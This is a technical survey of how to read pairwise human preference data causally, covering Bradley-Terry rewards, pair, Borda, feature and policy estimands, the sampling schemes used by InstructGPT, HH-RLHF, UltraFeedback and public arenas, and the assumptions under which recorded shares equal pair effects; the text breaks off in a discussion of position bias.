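# Causal Interpretation of Human Preference Data from Sampled Pairs of Model Outputs

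## Pairwise preference data and the causal question

Pairwise preference data record which of two language model replies to the same request a person chose. Developers use the data to train models to give replies more like the ones people chose, and to rank finished models against each other, as the public leaderboard LM Arena does with its visitors' votes.

Each record consists of a prompt x, two responses y and y', and a preference label L, which is 1 if the annotator chose y and 0 if the annotator chose y'. The annotator may be a paid worker or an ordinary user who was shown two replies instead of one. The two responses are a sample, selected by some procedure from the enormous number of ways a model can answer the prompt.

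In pairwise preference data, a record that y was preferred to y' describes only that one comparison. Developers usually want to know something broader, for example whether people like y in general, whether they like some feature that y has and y' lacks, or whether a model that tends to write like y is the better model. These questions are all about what causes people to choose as they do, but they have different answers.

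### From choices to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a model they have already tuned on good example replies. The model writes two answers to each prompt, a person picks the one they prefer, and the developer stores the choice. Some developers ask for rankings instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs.

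To get from choices to numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes the chance of each choice:

P(y preferred to y' | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The developer then trains a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the response that won and y_l for the one that lost, the quantity to minimise is

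Loss(r) = − Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where the sum runs over all the records. A record whose winner scores 1 above the loser adds 0.31 to the loss, and a record whose winner scores 1 below adds 1.31, so training pushes winners up and losers down. Only differences matter. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the loss where it was.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, drops the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the language model. It computes a response's reward from how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under the starting model.

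The Bradley-Terry model makes a fairly strong assumption about people's preferences. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give an example in *Preference learning made easy*. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real annotators' preferences may not follow this pattern, so it is safer to define the quantities of interest using preference probabilities rather than rewards.

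### The displayed pair as a treatment

Statisticians often describe causes in terms of potential outcomes. A drug's effect on a patient is the difference between her outcome if she takes it and her outcome if she does not, and only one of these can be observed. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this idea to preference data, with the displayed texts as the treatment and the label as the outcome. For every pair that could have appeared, each annotator has a potential outcome L(x; y, y'), which is the label they would give on seeing y and y' under the prompt x. When an annotator judges a pair, we observe only the label for that pair.

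Kobalczyk and van der Schaar count the prompt as part of the treatment. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) count only the two responses as the treatment and the prompt as context, which is more convenient when both responses always answer the same prompt.

In pairwise preference data, the treatment is the pair of texts shown to the annotator. The annotator compares the two texts and never labels either one alone, although datasets commonly store them under "chosen" and "rejected" as if these were properties of the texts. If a text is paired with a different alternative, the relevant potential outcome is a different one, and the text's label may well be reversed.

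Since no one can learn all of a single annotator's potential outcomes, analysts estimate averages over many annotators. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the labels as samples from a population preference relation. On this view, the probability that a record favors y is the share of the population that would choose y, written E[L(x; y, y')]. A dataset instead gives the share who chose y among the people who saw that pair. The two shares are equal only under certain conditions on how pairs were assigned to people.

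### Four quantities worth telling apart

The exact quantity that an analysis tries to learn is its estimand. Preference data invite at least four, and a small example separates them. Take the prompt "In what year did the Great Fire of London break out?" and three answers. The short correct answer is "1666." The long correct answer is a paragraph that gives 1666 and goes on to the bakery in Pudding Lane and the loss of the old St Paul's. The long wrong answer is the same paragraph with 1686 as the year. Suppose that in some population of annotators:

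- 70% choose the long correct answer over the short correct one
- 60% choose the long wrong answer over the short correct one
- 90% choose the long correct answer over the long wrong one

The numbers are invented, but they have an ordinary explanation. A paragraph looks more helpful than a bare "1666", and many people will not check its date. When people compare two nearly identical paragraphs, the date is the only difference left to judge.

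Annotators can favour long answers with factual errors over short correct ones. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers of about 50 and about 100 words to 40 general questions, planted errors in some of them, and collected choices from 377 crowd workers and 20 experts. They summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Among crowd workers, long answers with several major factual errors were rated 1025 and short correct answers 970. By the Elo formula, the long wrong answer would be expected to win about 58% of comparisons between the two, with a tie counted as half a win. Among experts, the ratings were 892 and 1029, so the short correct answer would be expected to win about 69%. The expert figure is less precise because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

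The **pair effect** is the probability that annotators choose y over y' for a fixed prompt, E[L(x; y, y')]. The three percentages in the list are pair effects and need no further computation. An analyst can state a pair effect by naming a prompt and two texts, without specifying a distribution over responses. It does depend on who is judging, as Wu and Aji's two groups show. It also averages over unrecorded facts about the judges that affect their choices, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context. The other three estimands share both properties, so we can hold the population of annotators fixed when comparing the four.

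**The Borda score.** A response has no win probability by itself. The Borda score, which takes its name from a voting rule, supplies one by drawing the rival from a stated distribution D:

Borda(y | x) = the average of E[L(x; y, y')] over rivals y' drawn from D

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, define a response's score as its average probability of being preferred to an alternative drawn from D, the distribution of alternative responses to the prompt. The long wrong answer's score depends heavily on D. Annotators prefer it to the short correct answer 60% of the time and to the long correct answer 10% of the time. If the alternatives come from a terse model that gives the short correct answer 90% of the time and the long correct one 10% of the time, the long wrong answer scores 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.55. If those two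 proportions are swapped, its score falls to 0.15, although the text and the annotators' preferences are unchanged. If the alternative is always the long correct answer, the long wrong answer scores 0.10 and the short correct answer scores 0.30, even though annotators usually prefer the long wrong answer when comparing those two directly.

Analysts often make D uniform without further comment. Siththaranjan and colleagues weight all alternatives equally, as do Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, when they define a Borda score for whole models on a leaderboard. A uniform D is still a choice, and it affects the scores. If a weak model joins such a leaderboard and loses nearly every comparison, the scores of all the others rise. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a more general version of the score, a sum over rivals with an explicit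 weight for each.

The Borda score matters in practice because training can recover it even when no one intends it to. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda scores, given unlimited comparisons of uniformly sampled pairs and a reward function that can take any form.

**The feature effect** is how much changing one attribute of a response, such as its length, changes the choice. We can't infer this effect from the long wrong answer's 60% against the short correct one, because the two texts differ in both length and correctness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the effect by comparing two responses that differ only in whether they have the feature, then averaging over the remaining features with weights the analyst must choose (an "analyst-defined density").

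In the example, the remaining feature is correctness. Among correct answers, the long version wins 70% of the time. Comparing wrong answers requires a fourth text, a bare "1686." Suppose the long wrong answer beats it 80% of the time. Then the effect of length is a 70% win rate if all the weight is on correct answers, and 75% if the weight is split equally between correct and wrong answers.

The average effect of an attribute can also depend on which responses one starts from. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which studies what reward models respond to, separates the average effect among responses that already have the attribute from the average among those that lack it, and warns that the two can differ substantially. The same distinction applies to people's choices. Suppose four out of five long answers in a collection are wrong and every short answer is right. If the effect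 of length is 0.70 for right answers and 0.80 for wrong ones, its average is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.78 over the long answers and 0.70 over the short ones.

Survey researchers use a version that compares both the original and the changed item with a third. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between profiles, of political candidates for instance, whose attributes the researcher has randomised. The standard estimand is the change in a profile's chance of winning when one attribute changes, averaged over its other attributes and over the competing profiles. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, credit it to Hainmueller and colleagues (2014). The effect again depends on the competitors. Lengthening the short correct answer raises its chance against the long wrong answer from 40% to 90%, a gain of 50 points. Against another copy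 of the short correct answer, its chance rises from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 points.

A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and its value is how often its outputs would be preferred. Zhang and Ranganath calculate this value by drawing a prompt from a prompt distribution, a response from the policy and a rival response from what they call an anchor distribution, then averaging the probability that the policy's response is preferred. When the prompt, response and rival are each a single fixed text, this average, called the win rate, is a pair effect. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that the win rate is the only evaluation, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, that follows the pair probability in the fixed-text case and weights prompts, responses and rivals by how often they occur.

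The choice of anchor can change which of two policies a developer would pick. Suppose a terse policy always gives the short correct answer, while a wordy policy gives the long wrong answer 80% of the time and the long correct answer otherwise. Comparisons between identical texts split evenly. Against an anchor that always gives the short correct answer, the wordy policy wins 62% of the time and the terse policy 50%. Against an anchor that always gives the long correct answer, the wordy policy wins 18% of the time and the terse policy 30%.

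Preferences also depend on the prompt, since annotators who like a paragraph about the Great Fire may not want one in reply to a request for a phone number. A policy's value depends on the prompt distribution even when its definition involves no comparison with another policy. For example, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines policy value as the expected reward of a policy's outputs, with the expectation taken over prompts, where the reward can be task success or a click.

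### What the sampled pairs can reveal

Every preference dataset comes from a sampling scheme, the procedure that decides which two responses to a prompt appear together. Its probabilities form the pair distribution, μ(y, y' | x), which is built into the dataset even if nobody chose it with a particular question in mind. A response's win rate across all its appearances is a Borda score against the rivals the scheme supplied, which may be very different from the rivals a developer cares about.

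Estimating a pair effect requires no distribution, but it does require labels on that pair, and most pairs never appear in the data. Suppose annotators compared the short correct answer with each of the long ones but never compared the two long ones with each other. A Bradley-Terry model fits these records perfectly, with rewards of 0 for the short correct answer, 0.85 for the long correct one and 0.41 for the long wrong one. It then predicts that the long correct answer beats the long wrong one 61% of the time. In this population it wins 90% of the time, and more labels on the same two pairs would not change the prediction.

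The central question about any set of sampled pairs is which of the four estimands, if any, we can learn from it. The answer depends first on how the pairs were selected.

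## How response pairs are drawn in practice

To collect preference data, a developer decides which models answer each prompt and which of their answers an annotator sees. In the simplest schemes the annotator sees whatever two answers come out, and the pair distribution is

μ(y, y' | x) = Σ s_jk(x) · π_j(y | x) · π_k(y' | x)

where the sum runs over pairs of models j and k. The matching probability s_jk(x) is the chance that prompt x goes to those two models, and π_j(y | x) is the chance that model j answers it with y. Developers set the matching probabilities directly. They influence the other two factors through their choice of models and through decoding settings, chiefly the temperature, which governs how often a model departs from its most probable next word.

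An analyst can sometimes calculate these probabilities afterwards. A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of one) it writes, and π_j(y | x) is the product of these probabilities over the whole response. To calculate it, the analyst needs the exact model, its settings and any hidden instructions that came with the prompt, and can only guess from the two texts alone.

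Other schemes generate more answers than the annotator will see and choose which ones to show based on their content. The formula doesn't apply to these pairs, and their probabilities are harder to recover.

### Draws from a single model

The simplest scheme draws two independent responses from one policy, so that μ(y, y' | x) = π(y | x) · π(y' | x). Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, call it the most common approach in academic papers. It favours responses the policy already tends to write. A response with a 1% chance appears in about 2% of pairs, and two particular responses of that kind appear together in about one in 5,000 pairs. The terse model from the Great Fire example, which gives the short correct answer 90% of the time and the long correct one otherwise, would produce two identical answers in 82% of pairs. It would never produce the long wrong answer, so we could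 not learn from its data how people judge that answer.

Sampling at a higher temperature makes a model's responses more varied. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports that below a certain temperature, a model's repeated responses are nearly identical and useless as pairs. This threshold differs between models and was about 0.9 for Gemma 2 2B.

InstructGPT's developers split each labeller's ranking into all its pairs. If the responses are independent draws from one policy, each pair has the same distribution as a pair drawn alone. But the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine are far from independent, since one person judged them all in one sitting and a ranking can't contain a cycle. When the developers shuffled the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted within one pass, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They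 then kept each ranking's pairs together and averaged the loss over them, so a ranking of nine counts no more than a ranking of four.

Most of InstructGPT's responses came from models trained on human-written examples, and some came from models also trained by reinforcement learning on earlier rankings. The 33,000 prompts came from labellers and customers using OpenAI's online test page. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts per customer and dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt.

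### Different models and training stages

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which many later experiments reuse, combines data collected in three stages. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with the company's models and, at each turn, chose between two responses from the same model or different ones.

- In the base stage, a single model with 52 billion parameters, not yet trained on preferences, wrote the responses. This gave 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.
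- In the second stage, the same model usually wrote 16 candidates, and a preference model trained on the base data selected the best. This added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 for harmlessness.
- In the "online" stage, the responses came from models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated about once a week for five weeks. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons.

The best of 16 responses falls in the top tenth of the model's output, as the preference model scores it, 81% of the time. It falls in the bottom half about once in 65,000 selections. Annotators in the second stage were therefore comparing responses already selected using an earlier group's labels.

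The prompts also depend on earlier labels. Each conversation continued from the response the crowdworker chose, so the second prompt contains the response chosen in the first comparison. In the harmlessness conversations, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful response, so later prompts follow the more harmful replies. Anthropic also discarded every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference.

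The public files contain little of this information. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) describes each line as holding a chosen and a rejected text, with the helpfulness data grouped by stage. That is not enough to work out which of the online models wrote a given response or how probable the response was.

Meta asked its annotators for Llama 2 to write a prompt and choose between responses from two different variants of the model, at varying temperatures. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that this was meant to make the responses more diverse, but its account of the collection doesn't list the variants or temperatures. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. It collected new ones from the latest models before each round of tuning, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on responses unlike those it was trained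 on. Meta excluded safety comparisons in which the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one.

For the multimodal version of Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a pool of the best recent models, refreshed weekly, from which the system picked models as annotators worked. With either procedure, μ changes during the project, so the finished dataset is a mixture of pairs drawn from different versions of μ. The weight of each version depends more on the collection schedule than on any question about preferences.

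### Pools of many models

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used a pool of 17 models, including GPT-4, Bard and three sizes of Llama 2. For each of 63,967 instructions, it drew four models at random, so any two given models both answered about 4.4% of the instructions. It also gave each model a randomly selected principle to follow, such as one on honesty, to vary the responses further. GPT-4 scored the responses, but the sampling would work the same way with human annotators.

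The pool includes several sizes of the same model family because Cui and colleagues wanted each writing style to appear in both good and bad responses, so that style alone would not indicate quality.

UltraFeedback's matching probabilities are exact and public for models but unknown for texts, because no outsider can compute the probability of Bard producing a particular paragraph. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing one response from each of five set-ups of downloadable models. It lists the temperature and top-p (a cut-off that excludes improbable tokens) for each set-up. The largest model runs at a temperature of 0.25 and the others at 0.7 to 1.0, so the strongest candidate is also likely to be the least varied.

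A further selection often determines which responses are paired. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe the UltraFeedback rule as pairing the highest-scoring of four responses with one of the other three at random. This rule excludes three of the six possible pairs, those among the other three responses.

### Public arenas

An arena such as LM Arena also draws on a pool of models, but its visitors write the prompts. The system sends each prompt to two models, and the visitor votes for one response or declares a tie. The prompts are whatever visitors ask, so nobody sets their distribution.

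The operator sets the matching probabilities, which need not be equal. An operator might give a newly listed model extra matches to rank it sooner, or match it mostly with its closest rivals. Either choice would change the models' overall win rates, which, like any Borda score, depend on the opponents they meet. Arenas usually fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which corrects for opponents' strength as long as the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes well.

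In their work on leaderboards, Frauen and colleagues let the matching probability depend on the prompt as well as on the two models. An analyst with the full log can estimate this probability by counting how often each match occurs on each kind of prompt. The probabilities of the texts are usually unavailable, since many models on a public leaderboard are proprietary.

### Pairs selected by a model's scores

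A developer who has a reward model can use it to select pairs: the policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the annotator compares the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists selecting the best or worst response among the common ways to build preference datasets. With N = 16, about 1% of the responses annotators see come from the middle half of the policy's score distribution. The comparisons are easy, and any bias in the reward model affects which pairs annotators see. If the reward model overrates length, most pairs will contain a long response and a short one.

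Some developers label pairs with a reward model instead of human annotators. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, a model generates four to ten responses at a temperature of 1, and the response that the reward model scores highest counts as preferred to all the others. These labels add no new information about human preferences, because the reward model's scores determine both the pair and the winner.

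Another approach has annotators compare pairs whose winner is hard for a model to predict. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, call random pairing the de facto standard and examine a rule that instead favours pairs with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. This value is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so annotators mostly see pairs predicted to be close.

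Melikidze and colleagues test InfoMax, a rule based on a different kind of uncertainty. An ensemble of small networks gives an upper and a lower estimate of p, and InfoMax selects the pair with the largest gap between them. The two rules may well disagree, because an evenly matched pair can have a small gap and a lopsided pair can have a large one. Both rules depend on the labels collected so far. Once the candidates exist, InfoMax selects one pair with probability one and every other pair with probability zero.

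### What open developers do now

In many recent open recipes for training language models, no human chooses between responses. Melikidze and colleagues report that Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 used a pool of models with an AI judge. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both from 2025, used a simpler method, which pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and records the large model's response as preferred. *Olmo 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, describes its pairs as "high-contrast". *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers combined this method with judge-labelled pairs and found the two complementary.

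Developers have practical reasons to prefer lopsided pairs. Melikidze and colleagues generated responses to the UltraFeedback prompts with 30 open models, applied several pairing rules to the same candidates, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset. An AI judge labeled all the pairs except the large-against-small ones. The table shows the gain over the starting model, first in mean score on four benchmarks after DPO, then on a reward-model benchmark.

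| Pairing rule | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses at random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four against a random other | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise. Large gaps in quality clearly help DPO. The fixed pair of Qwen models gives the best DPO results but is by far the worst training data for a reward model, so no single pairing rule is best for both purposes. A developer who chooses a pairing rule by the first column will also collect few close comparisons, which are the ones most likely to divide annotators.

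A fixed pair of models has a further drawback, which Curci and colleagues work out exactly. Suppose the large model shows some feature of style, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its responses and the small model in a share p_r. Someone who sees only that feature, and guesses when both responses have it or both lack it, can identify the "preferred" response with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

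If the shares are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%, even if bullet points don't improve quality. More data from the same two models would not reduce it. When Curci and colleagues trained a small Olmo 2 model on such pairs, its average benchmark score fell by 0.14 points, whereas training on the original dataset, which used many models and an AI judge, raised it by 4.80. This seems to conflict with the strong DPO result in the table. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because much of the DPO result comes from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that Curci and colleagues didn't use, and the trained models also differ.

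All these details come from developers who publish their methods. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2022, and neither company appears to have published the candidates, temperatures or pairing rules used for its current models. Outsiders therefore can't tell what distribution of pairs was used in training them.

### Candidates that are too alike

Even a well-documented scheme can fail if the models all write similar responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared people's preferences with the output of 21 leading models. For each of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, they prepared one balanced response and two that leaned towards opposite values. One set of prompts contrasted secular with traditional values, and another contrasted self-expression with "survival" values (economic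 and physical security). The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose among the three prepared responses and a default one from Llama 3.3.

Participants' choices varied widely in every country. The models, answering the same prompts in English at a temperature of 1, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants scored within the models' range on both scales. The others were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the 21 models. The comparison may overstate the gap somewhat, because participants chose from a menu that included both extremes while the models wrote freely, and because the AI judge that placed the models on the scales was 80–91% accurate.

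Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses to the same prompt from a single model, about the most that annotators usually see. On average, only 15% of these sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature did not reliably raise these percentages, since more random wording does not bring more varied values. The models could write the missing responses, however. When the researchers asked a model for four responses representing diverse values, the percentages rose to 60% and 53%, respectively.

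They then tested whether training could pick up a preference from such candidates. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset built to capture diverse views, whose opening responses came independently from 21 models. (In later turns, PRISM draws all candidates from the model that the participant preferred in the first.) An AI judge labelled each pair according to one chosen value, such as traditional values, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. Models trained on PRISM's own responses beat the originals on that value at a rate close to chance, while those trained on the deliberately varied responses won about 70–90% of the time. The same judge made the labels and scored the results, so this experiment doesn't show what people would like. But the labelling rule was the same in each case, so the candidates probably caused the difference.

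Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response can never appear in the data. This can hold exactly only for a policy that adjusts each response separately. In a real network, training on other responses also shifts the probability of the missing one, but that shift isn't based on any annotator's judgement of the missing response.

Zhang and colleagues later collected the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three deliberately varied responses and one default response. The varied responses come from a single request, so they depend on one another, and their joint probability is not the product of their individual probabilities.

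The table below compares the schemes. When a scheme uses a policy or reward model trained on earlier labels, its choice of pairs depends on those labels, even if the draws themselves are random.

| Scheme | What it over-represents | Can the pair probabilities be recovered? | Did earlier labels affect the choice of pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two draws from one policy | Responses the policy writes often | Yes, with the model and its settings | Only if the policy was trained on labels |
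| Rankings split into pairs (InstructGPT) | The same, with many related pairs per prompt | Yes, with the models and their settings | Partly, through the later policies |
| Successive models (HH-RLHF, Llama 2) | Recent models; in part of HH-RLHF, high scorers | Not from the public HH-RLHF files or the published account of Llama 2 | Yes |
| Random draws from a pool (UltraFeedback) | Contrasts between dissimilar models | For models, yes; for texts, only if every model is available | No, unless scores then select the pair |
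| Best against worst of N | Both extremes of the reward model's scale | Approximately, with the policy, N and the reward model | Yes |
| Large model against small model | Habits of style that separate the two models | Yes, if both models are available | Not directly; model size decides the pair and the label |
| Most uncertain pair | Close calls or unfamiliar responses | Only with the candidates and the model's state at each step | Yes |
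| Public arena | Visitors' favourite topics and frequently matched models | For models, from a full log; for texts, rarely | Only if the operator uses past votes to match models |

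## The conditions for a causal reading of a comparison

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state three assumptions under which the share of recorded labels that favour y over y' equals the pair effect:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the annotator's potential outcome for the displayed pair, so L = L(X; Y, Y').
- Unconfoundedness: the potential outcome L(x; y, y') is independent of the prompt and pair the annotator receives. People who would choose y are no more likely than anyone else to see it beside y'.
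- Positivity: every combination of a prompt and two responses has a chance of appearing that is above 0 and below 1.

### The proof and its corollary

The proof takes two steps:

E[L(x; y, y')]
= E[L(x; y, y') | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'] (by unconfoundedness and positivity)
= E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'] (by consistency)

The first line averages over everyone, including the many people who never see the pair. The second line averages only over those who do. Under unconfoundedness, the average stays the same because whether a person sees the pair is unrelated to how they would judge it. Positivity guarantees that some people see the pair, so the second average is defined. The last line replaces the potential label with the recorded one.

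Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then add the Bradley-Terry model, in which the pair effect equals σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y')). Writing p for the recorded share and inverting σ gives

R(x, y) − R(x, y') = log( p / (1 − p) )

The labels determine only the difference between the rewards of the two responses in a pair, which stays the same when both rewards rise by the same amount. Because both responses answer the same prompt, that amount can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 3 for an answer about history and 1 for a recipe therefore doesn't show that people were happier with the answer about history.

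This corollary assumes that one reward function fits all annotators, which the proof does not. Suppose the true gap is 3 for half the annotators and −1 for the other half. Their average gap is 1, and 61% of them choose y. The 61% is still a correct pair effect, but it converts to a gap of only 0.45.

### Unequal sampling and the pair effect

Most sampling schemes in use satisfy unconfoundedness within a prompt. When a program draws the pair using only the prompt and random numbers, nothing about the annotator can influence the draw, even if some pairs are more likely to be drawn than others.

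To see why, let w_a be annotator a's share of the judgements on prompt x, let μ_a(y, y' | x) be the chance that this annotator sees the pair, and let L_a be the label they would give. With many judgements, the share of recorded labels that favour y is

Σ w_a · μ_a(y, y' | x) · L_a / Σ w_a · μ_a(y, y' | x)

where both sums run over annotators. If μ_a is the same for everyone, it cancels, and what remains is Σ w_a · L_a, the pair effect among the people who judge that prompt. (Those people may be unusual, for example when medical experts write the medical prompts, but that bias comes from the prompts and not from the pairing.)

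The size of μ affects only precision. Suppose 700 of 1,000 annotators would choose the long correct answer over the short one. If the pair has a 50% chance of appearing, about 500 people judge it, and the standard error of the recorded share is 2 percentage points. If it has a 1% chance, about 10 people judge it and the standard error is 14 points. The expected share is 70% in both cases.

In their survey of causal methods, Frauen and colleagues note that some responses are more likely than others to reach annotators, and give this as an example of selective data. These unequal probabilities are a problem for a pair effect only if they differ between annotators. Even showing the best and worst of 16 responses, as scored by a reward model, is not a problem if the scheme is the same for all annotators. The unequal probabilities do, however, change any average taken across pairs, such as a Borda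 score.

Random pairing supports a causal reading only when both outputs answer the same prompt, so comparisons across prompts are less safe. Frauen and colleagues describe a router that sends harder questions to a larger model, which can make the larger model look worse in the logs.

It also supports a causal reading only for comparisons of whole texts, not of their individual features. *Search Arena* (2025), which presents a dataset of more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web, relates features of the responses to users' votes and describes this analysis as "purely correlational rather than causal".

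### When the pair depends on the annotator

The cancellation fails if μ_a is correlated with annotators' preferences. Personalisation is the clearest example. Suppose half the population likes detail and chooses the long correct answer 90% of the time, while the other half chooses it 50% of the time, so the pair effect is 70%. A service that uses its records of past chats shows the pair to 80% of the people who like detail and 20% of the others. The recorded share is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82. More data from the same service would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 70%.

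With full personalisation, even the texts differ from person to person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote one answer with access to nine notes about the participant and the other without them. Hardly anyone else could have received the same two texts, so we cannot estimate a population-wide pair effect for them.

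The researchers could still compare the two ways of writing an answer, since every participant saw one of each. Under an ordinary instruction to use the notes where relevant, participants preferred the answer with notes 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, and otherwise called them about the same. Even this result is limited in scope, because another model had selected 15 of each participant's 100 queries, favouring those where the notes changed the answer most.

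Conversations cause a subtler problem because people's earlier choices affect which pairs they judge later. In PRISM, all later candidates come from the model each participant first preferred, so people who like wordy answers go on to judge pairs from wordy models. An analyst can restore the random draw by treating the whole conversation, and the model behind it, as part of the prompt. But the participants who reached that point did so through their own choices, and there may be only one of them.

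A "regenerate" button collects comparisons from users who are dissatisfied with the first response. Suppose 1,000 users receive response y, and the 300 who dislike it ask for another and then say which of the two they prefer. If 80% of these 300 prefer the new response, but only 40% of the other 700 would have, the new response's win rate is 80% in the data but would be 52% among all 1,000 users.

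Selecting pairs based on an annotator's own earlier labels can bias the results in the other direction. A developer might save money by skipping comparisons whose winner a model can predict from the annotator's past choices. If this removes the long-against-short comparison for 80% of the people who like detail and for none of the others, the recorded share falls from 70% to 57%.

A selection rule based on other people's labels doesn't have this flaw, because each new annotator's judgement played no part in the choice of pair. It can still distort simple averages. Suppose y and another response are equally popular, and the developer collects a second label only if the first annotator rejects y. Averaging y's win rates over many such pairs gives 62.5%, even though each annotator is equally likely to choose either response. Dividing the total number of choices of y by the total number of labels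 gives the correct 50%.

Some of these biases can be corrected. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a conditional version of their assumptions, in which unconfoundedness and positivity need to hold only among annotators who share some characteristic C. In the personalisation example, an analyst who knows which users like detail can calculate the figure for each group, 90% and 50%, then average them to recover 70%. That doesn't work for the regenerate button, because satisfied users never see the second response and so their group has no labels to average.

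Changing the model during data collection can create the same dependence by accident. If the crowdworkers in the last week of HH-RLHF's online stage had different tastes from those in the first week, the pair distribution varied with the annotator, and an analyst would need to know the week of each comparison to correct for this.

### What the annotator actually sees

Consistency is a substantive assumption. The notation L(x; y, y') includes only a prompt and two texts, so the label must not depend on anything else about how those texts reach the annotator, most obviously which text is on the left.

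*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) combined the judgements of three to five annotators for most pairs. The second response won in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with the rest balanced. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Their data can't separate these explanations, but randomising the order of the responses would have. *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of models' social intelligence, reports a similar tilt in human votes, with 43.63% for option B and 39.23% for option A.

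Position seems to matter most when people have little other basis for choosing. Of the 5.1-point gap in HelpSteer2-Preference, 3.7 points come from pairs where the combined verdict was only "slightly better". *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an extreme case that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977. Shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason.

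Randomising the order gives a well-defined pair effect, averaged over the two layouts. It does not fully rescue the reward difference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show this for language models that act as judges, some of which have enormous position effects. One model chose the first response in more than 99% of judgements when it saw the same pairs in both orders. If g is the reward gap and b the pull of the first position, the average over both orders is

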